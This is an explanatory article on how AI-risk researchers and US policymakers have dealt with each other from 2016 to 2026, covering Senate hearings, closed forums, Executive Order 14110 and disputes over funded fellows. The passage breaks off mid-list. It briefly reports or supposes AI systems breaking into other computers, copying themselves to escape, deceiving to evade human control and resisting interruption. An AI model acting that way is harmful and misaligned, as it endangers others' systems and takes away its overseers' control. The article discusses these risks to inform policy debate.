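# AI-Risk Researchers and US Government AI Policymakers: Dialogue, Respect and the Role of Critics

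## The people, the institutions and the ways they meet

AI-risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including through loss of human control. Some work at companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and others work at universities or nonprofits. The US policymakers they deal with are federal officials, appointees, advisers and members of Congress. Researchers have testified before these policymakers, advised them, worked for them and campaigned against them. In 2016 the White House gathered researchers' views through workshops and a call for written comments. By the autumn of 2026 the subject had become an election issue. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland cited a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter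 AI guardrails.

### The researchers and their worry

AI-risk researchers' central worry is that companies may build a system that outdoes people at most mental work before anyone knows how to control it. If its aims then conflict with human ones, the system will usually get its way because it is more capable.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) laid out the reasoning behind this in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different settings, which puts no limit on what the goals are. A very intelligent system will therefore not come to see a foolish goal as foolish. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and improve its own abilities. They conceded that experts agreed on little about when such a system might arrive, or whether it would. They argued for working on the problem anyway as a precaution,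 just as a city might build for earthquakes it will probably not have.

Outsiders tend to treat people who worry about AI risk as one group. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, separates "safetyists", who do the research and call publicly for regulation, from effective altruists, who fund much of the work and belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The two groups overlap. The guide lists Eliezer Yudkowsky under effective altruism, though he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research. The overlap has mattered in Washington. Eastland reported that officials there distrusted the groups best placed to test AI models because many of them had ties to effective altruism.

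Many people who study AI's harms are not AI-risk researchers in this sense. People in the "AI ethics" camp work on biased hiring software, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction. Accelerationists, by contrast, want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions.

### Who makes policy, and with what powers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science, technology and their budgets, and tries to coordinate the agencies' work on them. Congress created it in 1976, according to the front matter of the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It can convene people, ask for public comments and draft plans, but it does not license or fine anyone.

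Presidents also pick personal advisers on AI, whose standing depends on whether the president listens to them. The venture capitalist David Sacks was Donald Trump's first AI "czar", an informal title. In October 2026 it passed to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has no background in the tech industry, as The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) noted. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report to the president. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only the superhuman kind.) Sacks still has access to the administration, since Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists him among the outside participants. The president's advisers disagree about regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described Treasury Secretary Scott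 Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles as quietly encouraging some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

The Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies give its staff access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, so they can look for abilities that bear on national security. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 such evaluations. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody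 in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it.

The Commerce Department, which oversees the testing body, has stronger powers. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the effect on one of them a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users. Transformer's account of the decision shows why an organisation chart can be an unreliable guide to power. The testing body seems to have examined the model days beforehand, but the outcome depended on a contest among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the commerce secretary.

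The Pentagon has power mostly as a customer. It decides which AI systems the armed forces use and on what terms, through an office it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's mission is to build a military that puts AI systems first. The Pentagon is also a large enough customer to punish companies. When Anthropic insisted on limits to military uses of its model, the government claimed that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that can make a firm lose defence work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece, treats the move as bullying.

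Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and it can summon or question almost anyone. In September 2026, according to the New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Senator Josh Hawley demanded details from OpenAI about an attack by its systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune was helping to draft a bill on safeguards for the riskiest models. The power to legislate matters because so much of the present arrangement is voluntary. Eastland reported that the safety accord company heads signed with Trump on September 29 carries no legal weight, though the president called it "morally binding". Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force has no authorisation from Congress.

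### Channels of contact

Officials control some of the channels. Congressional committees choose their witnesses, one of whom was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation of powerful models. Private briefings also need a willing official. Eastland says that some of the firms hoping to audit AI models have met the testing body this way. Researchers can also be appointed as officials. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, became head of AI safety at the testing body. The government can also remove appointees, as the White House did in April 2026 with Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the body's director. Under a fellowship, an outside organisation pays for someone to work in a government office for a year or so. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit,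 runs one for congressional offices and federal agencies.

Other channels need no invitation. Anyone may answer a public request for comments, as MIRI did in 2016, or sign an open letter. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) records that more than 8,000 people signed a letter that came out of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and called for safe and beneficial AI. An employee may also resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic on September 8, 2026.

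Testimony and written comments go into a public record, so historians can compare them with the policy that followed. A private briefing may leave only a diary entry, though it may well be where the persuading happens. Anyone who judges influence from documents will therefore tend to credit the people who spoke in public.

### Brokers, advocates and epistemic communities

Experts can use their access to officials in different ways. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes several roles, two of which recur in arguments about AI. An issue advocate tries to narrow an official's choices, often to a single one, while an honest broker tries to clarify the choices or add to them. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the decision to them. He considers advocacy fundamental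 to a healthy democracy, but he scorns the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

In *Introduction*, Peter Haas (1992) defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they do not understand, though they often admit this only after a crisis.

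A hypothetical briefing illustrates the two ideas. An AI company discloses that its agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have broken into another firm's computers. Two days later, a Senate aide calls a researcher at a nonprofit and asks her for an hour-long briefing.

As an honest broker, the researcher tells the aide that the Senate could rely on existing computer-crime law, make companies report such break-ins, require outside tests before release, or forbid the release of frontier models without a licence. She explains the drawbacks of each option and where evidence is lacking. As an issue advocate, she tells the aide that the senator should back licences, and gives her reasons. If she says instead that science has shown licences to be necessary, she becomes a stealth advocate, because research cannot settle how much risk a country should accept, even if it can establish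 how often agents break out.

Haas's idea draws attention to why the aide called and whom the aide calls next. The break-in was a shock and nobody in the office could explain it, which is the situation Haas had in mind. If the next three experts agree on the cause and want roughly the same things done, the office may adopt their view of the problem without noticing that there are others. If they contradict one another, Haas's survey of earlier research suggests that politics will settle the question. The aide may instead be looking for a witness to support a licensing bill the senator already has, and an outsider could not tell that call from a real request for an explanation. Haas allowed for this too, and some of the scholarship he drew on assumes that leaders defer to experts only when the advice serves ends they already have.

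Members of an epistemic community may find it hard to act as honest brokers. They share values and a policy project by definition, so even a scrupulous list of options from one of them is likely to reflect what the group considers worth listing. Pielke partly concedes this, since he thinks a single person can rarely be an honest broker and that committees do it better. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, which draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, proposes a different ideal, the thoughtful partisan, who admits to serving particular interests and values but tries to help solve a common problem instead of closing off choices. That seems a fairer standard for researchers who took up AI risk because it frightened them.

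Whether AI-risk researchers form an epistemic community at all is open to doubt. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that scholars had applied the term too narrowly, mostly to scientists, and a looser reading would make room for the campaigners and former employees who matter in AI. Belfield applied the idea to the AI community as a whole, using five conditions for influence taken from Cross. Such a network persuades more easily when:

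- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- its members can reach decision-makers and understand them;
- the subject is technical, with respected data, and the network's aims fit the norms of existing institutions;
- policy is still at an early or technocratic stage;
- its members are credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield judged in 2020 that these conditions mostly held, but expected the opportunity to shrink as the issue became more political. The polls and party quarrels of 2026 show that the issue has become more political, as Belfield expected.

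### Three meanings of "critic"

The word "critic" is confusing here because people use it for three groups with different aims. Some critics are researchers who object to what the government does. For instance, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme amounted to compulsory licensing. Researchers of this kind do not necessarily fear an AI catastrophe.

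Other critics are officials and commentators who object to the researchers. Sacks has dismissed calls for more safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. After Coxon's resignation, the Defense Department published a post supporting "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Some people break with their own side. Coxon accused two former employers of gambling with people's lives. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, has called for a national AI regulator while the president resists tighter rules. Such people have a particular kind of credibility because an audience cannot attribute their views to group loyalty. They can also lose access for speaking out.

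### The starting point in 2016

In 2016 the Obama White House considered the fear of superhuman AI and mostly set it aside. OSTP held five public workshops that year, asked for written comments and received 161. In October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

The experts disagreed widely in their comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints a selection of them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had brought worries about AI risk to a wide audience, proposed four research topics, including how to stop an intelligent program from resisting interruption. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), replied in effect that most AI researchers were sceptical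 of superintelligence, though he too wanted money for safety research. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

The council's technology committee accurately described the fear that machines might design better machines, quickly surpass their makers and leave humanity "extinct at worst". But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and fund research on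 longer-term ones.

The second argument depends on the first. If general AI is decades off, better security and more research are sensible under either view. As it gets closer, the two views call for different policies, because a licence requirement or a pause gives up a great deal if the fears are mistaken and may be indispensable if they are not. Much of the later dispute between researchers and officials is about whether general AI is now close enough for that choice to matter.

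The committee allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. It recommended that officials watch for milestones and report on them to senior leaders, and that companies tell the government when a milestone seemed near. The milestone that researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. The committee gave the example of a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry, all tasks that ordinary chatbots now do.

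MIRI called the result "very promising". But Bill Hibbard, whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* appeared in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that low expectations of AI had led to weak recommendations on transparency.

### Four questions for each case

The dealings between researchers and officials from 2023 to 2026 are easier to compare if the same four questions are asked about each case: who got access, how each side described the other, what policy text or action changed, and what else could explain the change. The 2016 episode is a reasonable case to try them on first.

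Anyone could send a comment, and one of the workshops dealt specifically with safety and control. The two sides were courteous, but the committee attributed the hopeful view of AI to "many researchers" and the fearful one to science fiction and some influential industry leaders, although Bostrom and MIRI had both written in. The committee's text gained advice on milestones and long-term research, and it cited a MIRI paper on the poor record of AI forecasts.

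The hardest question is usually whether the researchers' advice changed what the government did. AI-risk researchers had asked for long-term safety research, and the committee recommended some. But AAAI had also asked for safety research, while rejecting the fear behind MIRI's request, and any government might want warning of a major change in technology. Barack Obama had also been talking to people such as Elon Musk, and told *Wired* that there was "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks of general intelligence. The committee might have written much the same thing if MIRI had sent nothing.

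## Risk researchers and their critics before the Senate in 2023

On March 30, 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a MIRI researcher's prediction of human extinction, and people in the room laughed. That December, MIRI's chief executive met with the Senate majority leader to discuss "doomsday scenarios". The subject had become respectable in those nine months, but federal law had barely changed.

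### The White House briefing

The researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just published an article in TIME magazine. An open letter released that week had asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Yudkowsky wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his reason. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances".

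Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the matter at the White House daily briefing. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October. Doocy then cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", without naming Yudkowsky or TIME, and read out the prediction that everyone would die. He asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". The transcript records laughter at that point, and Jean-Pierre laughed too.

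Much of the laughter was due to Doocy's deadpan delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on first. She said the administration was taking AI "very seriously", but her answers did not address Yudkowsky's claim. She mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times, and the blueprint she kept returning to was about building safety, civil rights and civil liberties into AI products, not about a system that nobody could control. She thanked Doocy for "the drama" and moved on. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of an American journalist. Nobody treated Yudkowsky's claim as one that a government might have to answer, though they weren't rude to him.

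### The hearing of May 16

Seven weeks later a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings meant "to write the rules of AI", as its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, put it. He began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. None of them worked mainly on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, did not testify, though its memorandum was entered into the record.

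The witnesses made their most specific requests in reply to Senator John Kennedy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kennedy told them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked each for two or three rules in plain English.

Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, an agency that could recall products afterwards, and money for safety research. Montgomery wanted Congress to define the riskiest uses of AI and to make companies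 assess the impact of those uses and disclose what data they train on.

Montgomery differed from the other two over what the law should regulate. Altman's proposed licence would apply to a model because of what it can do, before anyone has decided how to use it. IBM's "precision regulation" would set rules for particular uses, such as elections, rather than for the model itself. Senator Mazie Hirono saw the difficulty with this, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Anyone worried about loss of control can also object that if a system acts on its own, there may be no human-chosen use for a regulator to restrict.

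Senator Lindsey Graham could not understand how IBM could oppose an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery conceded when he questioned her that some tools might need a licence, and she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

A licensing scheme also needs a threshold above which it applies. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest one to apply would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents. He thought this would be more accurate but harder. Open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and alter, would mostly fall below the threshold, as would startups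 and independent researchers.

Extinction hardly came up. Blumenthal read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This was much milder than the sentence Blumenthal had read, and Altman did not specify how severe the harm might be.

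No one defended the six-month pause either. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the letter's signatories were right. Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back mass release until a developer had shown that its product was safe. Altman said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he objected to a pause of fixed length because no one had said what should happen after the six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

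The senators were friendly. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new regime, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Marcus, who had just accused the industry of "corporate irresponsibility", said Altman was sincere about the dangers.

The senators were less confident in the proposed remedy, a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the firms they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus similarly worried that heavy rules would keep out small competitors and change little else. Blumenthal warned that a new agency without its own scientific expertise would be helpless because the companies would "run circles" around it.

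### The extinction statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed four signatories first: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the heads of two leading laboratories, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

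The statement asked for no pause, licence or agency, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. This also made it useless as a guide to policy, because an official could agree with every word and do nothing. But it did change who held the view. In March the White House had faced one man from a small institute, while anyone who laughed at the view now would be laughing at two of the most honoured scientists in the field.

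The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. It is reasonable to suspect this of company heads, because a firm that calls its product a possible threat to humanity is also calling it very powerful. Marketing explains the scientists' support less well, since Bengio was a university professor and Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

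### The hearing of July 25

When the subcommittee met again in July, Blumenthal himself raised extinction in his opening remarks. This time the witnesses had worked on the problem: Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had studied the control of AI for a decade; and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), records a change in Blumenthal's position. In May he had said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures. Now he had "come to the conclusion" that AI needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it to research defences against systems that escape control.

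That is the clearest shift by any official in the two transcripts, and its cause is hard to establish. He had read the witnesses' written testimony, but he had also talked privately with both Altman and Amodei. He mentioned those conversations in passing at the hearings, and there is no public record of what was said in them.

The previous Friday, seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on security, testing and transparency. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". The witnesses mostly proposed ways to go further.

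Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the specialised knowledge that makes such weapons hard to produce. The models could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from these results, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. The senators had to take that forecast largely on trust, since it rested on a company's own study. He asked for tight control of the AI chip supply chain, compulsory safety tests before release (some run by the government's national security experts), and funding to improve the tests. He said that regulation without reliable measurement would be a "rubber stamp".

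Bengio told the senators that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years. He called for licences, independent audits and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also proposed a network of secure, nonprofit laboratories to work on defences against a rogue AI, spread across several allied countries so that the others could continue if one country stopped being a democracy. He said the right regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI a hundredfold, but he did not show the senators how he had arrived at that figure.

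Russell discussed how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Designers can give a system a goal that is slightly wrong, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell said the designers of language models do not even know what the systems' goals are. He supported licences and an agency, and proposed a few flat prohibitions, including a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people and an automatic shutdown for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

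He also wanted the government to force products that broke the rules off the market until their makers could show that the violation would not recur. He argued that no agency could match the research of companies trying to build general AI, which by his figures were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. But a company facing a recall would have to pay to understand its own systems or go out of business.

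The three agreed that the danger was serious and that companies could not be left to police themselves, but they differed on several practical points:

- **A new agency.** Russell had "no doubt" that the country would need one. Amodei was "agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, so long as something was in place by 2025 or 2026.
- **Proof of safety.** Russell favoured methods that give mathematical guarantees. Amodei relied on testing, and admitted that some dangerous systems would probably pass.
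- **Open models.** Bengio wanted the government to stop companies from publishing any more large trained models. Amodei thought the ones already published carried limited risk, and was worried about their successors.

Amodei also disagreed with Marcus about Auto-GPT, a program that let a chatbot take actions on the internet. Marcus had told the senators in May that it frightened him. Amodei thought such programs were not yet very effective or very dangerous, but might be "a taste of the future".

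*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests how the hearing struck people in the movement. Its author had planned to collect a handful of quotations about existential risk and was surprised to find so many.

The senators accepted extinction as a topic but did not make it their priority, and much of their questioning was about other things. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply, and reports that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent material for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar asked about scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice, and Marsha Blackburn asked about Nashville's songwriters. Even Blumenthal, who took extinction most seriously, discussed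 it alongside job losses, and he told the witnesses that a pause would not happen in the middle of a "gold rush".

### The closed forum of December 6

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private AI Insight Forums from September to December. The eighth was on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for possible solutions. Each participant had submitted a written statement of up to five pages.

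The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio, Russell and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, as guests, along with staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also lists two prominent sceptics, Andrew Ng of the investment firm AI Fund and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) adds a representative of the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

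*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. Bourgon told the senators that such systems would be different in kind, so Congress could not rely on the "same playbook" it had used for fifty years. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) drew partly on Russell's July testimony. Russell introduced himself as an AI researcher with more than 40 years' experience who was motivated by the technology's benefits, which made it harder to dismiss him as its enemy.

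Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and described AI as a general-purpose technology with many beneficial uses. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, went further and listed "AI Doomerism" among the greatest technological risks of the period. He complained that a "loud chorus" was predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", and feared this would frighten the public and lead to regulation that held back useful products.

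The two sides were arguing about the burden of proof. Casado wanted evidence before Congress acted, which is how it regulates most products. But nobody can collect data on a loss of control that has not happened, and if Bourgon was right, convincing data might arrive too late. In Casado's view, though, an argument that needs no data could justify almost any restriction. Amodei's proposal in July offered a partial solution, because regulators can test a model for dangerous abilities before it has harmed anyone. It would not have satisfied Bourgon if those abilities could appear faster than the tests improved.

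The participants seem to have disagreed politely. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that some were more convinced of the threat, while others doubted that general AI would come soon. Bourgon told the paper that there was "a general acknowledgment" of problems that already needed attention.

A drawback of the closed format is that how far anyone shifted is unknown. When the series opened with a meeting of technology billionaires, Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the public could not hear what powerful companies were telling Congress. Schumer answered that people speak more candidly in private and that the forums would add to the committees' public hearings, not replace them. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* tried to make up for the secrecy by recording who attended and asking participants to send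 in any material they had.

Schumer's office partly met the objection by publishing the written statements, including those of Bourgon and Casado. But December has no equivalent of the July transcript, which shows Russell and Amodei answering the same question about what Congress should do and differing over an agency. The closest substitute is Schumer's own account of what everyone could agree on. According to *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), one such point was that competition among open-source developers could make AI safer, provided that the leading companies took a more modular approach. That is in tension with Bengio's plea in July against publishing more large models. Bengio was on the guest list, but the public cannot tell whether he objected.

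### From the requests to the roadmap

In May 2024 the four senators who had hosted the forums published a roadmap for AI policy, which was a list of suggestions for Senate committees rather than a bill. Comparing the roadmap with the main requests of 2023 shows how much the senators kept.

| Request in 2023 | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Federal law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release (Altman, Marcus, Amodei) | Committees should work out when to require such tests, and support common methods of testing and auditing | No general duty to test |
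| Licences for powerful models (Altman, Bengio, Russell) | No licensing scheme | No licensing statute |
| Preparation for general AI (Bengio, Russell, Bourgon) | Committees should define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then design a policy | A Pentagon committee to study it, under the defence act for 2026 |
| Public money for safety research and measurement (Marcus, Amodei, Bengio) | At least $32 billion a year for civilian AI innovation of all kinds | No funding on that scale |

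The four senators who wrote the roadmap turned the demand for testing into a question for further study. They left out licensing, although Altman, two eminent professors and several senators had backed it. Blumenthal and Hawley had included a licence in their own legislative framework in September 2023, but neither was one of the four. The witnesses had had the most success with the senators who ran the hearings, and other senators wrote the roadmap. Those senators had also spent the autumn listening to people like Ng and Casado, and by then President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, which made a new law seem less urgent.

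The passage on general AI is the best evidence that the researchers had some effect. In 2016 the White House's technology committee decided that concerns about general AI should have little influence on current policy. Eight years later four senators, two from each party, wanted Congress to estimate the danger, which Ng and Casado probably would not have requested.

Even so, the researchers had a great deal of help. Hawley said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". ChatGPT had since made it widely known. Senators of both parties also said that they had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Some had wanted a regulator before any of the witnesses recommended one. Peter Welch, for example, had sponsored a bill for a digital commission the year before, when he was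 still in the House. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had products to sell and drew more attention than any nonprofit, were also talking about general AI.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made one of the harms discussed in 2023 a federal crime. It forbids publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Blumenthal had mentioned such images in July 2023, and Bengio had told Klobuchar that counterfeiting people should carry penalties at least as heavy as counterfeiting money. But teenage victims and Melania Trump, who campaigned for the bill, did much more to get it passed than Blumenthal or Bengio did.

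## Safety researchers and funded fellows inside the executive branch

On October 30, 2023, while the Senate was still holding its private forums, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks and required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. The senators had heard from AI-risk researchers as outside witnesses, but some of the people who reportedly helped draft the order worked for an institute that received money from a leading funder of AI-risk research. Critics soon asked whose interests they were serving.

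### The order's reporting rule

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out the reporting rule in section 4.2, which covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that could do well at tasks dangerous to national security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The legal definition, issued in October, thus included a version of the warning about uncontrollable AI that reporters at the White House had laughed at in March.

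Companies building or planning to build such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence.

Nobody could measure the dangerous abilities reliably, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the department settled on a better definition, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion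 tokens would just cross the line:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

Altman had told the Senate in May that a computing threshold would be the easiest kind to apply. By most outside estimates, GPT-4 fell well below this threshold, so the rule would mainly cover the next generation of models. The rule was also much weaker than the licences that Altman, Bengio and Russell had asked for, because companies had to disclose their safety test results but did not need permission to train or release a model.

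### Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND

Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico published an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who were helping Schumer with AI, each had a fellow. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

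The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains such fellows and helps them find posts. A Chronicle of Philanthropy profile presented it as a response to lawmakers' difficulty keeping up with new technology. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and their placements lasted one or two years. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and another of the couple's charities gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones.

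In December Politico reported that employees of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rule. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had held senior technology posts in the Biden White House until June 2022. In October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff at a meeting that their analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action", and that he expected the executive action the following week.

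### The charge of undue influence

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, developed the charge most fully. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies about outside-funded staff, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced, and in September he wrote to Matheny. Put in order, his argument has six steps:

- Open Philanthropy paid for AI work at RAND and for fellows in government.
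- Its main donor, and some of the people it supported, had ties to leading AI companies.
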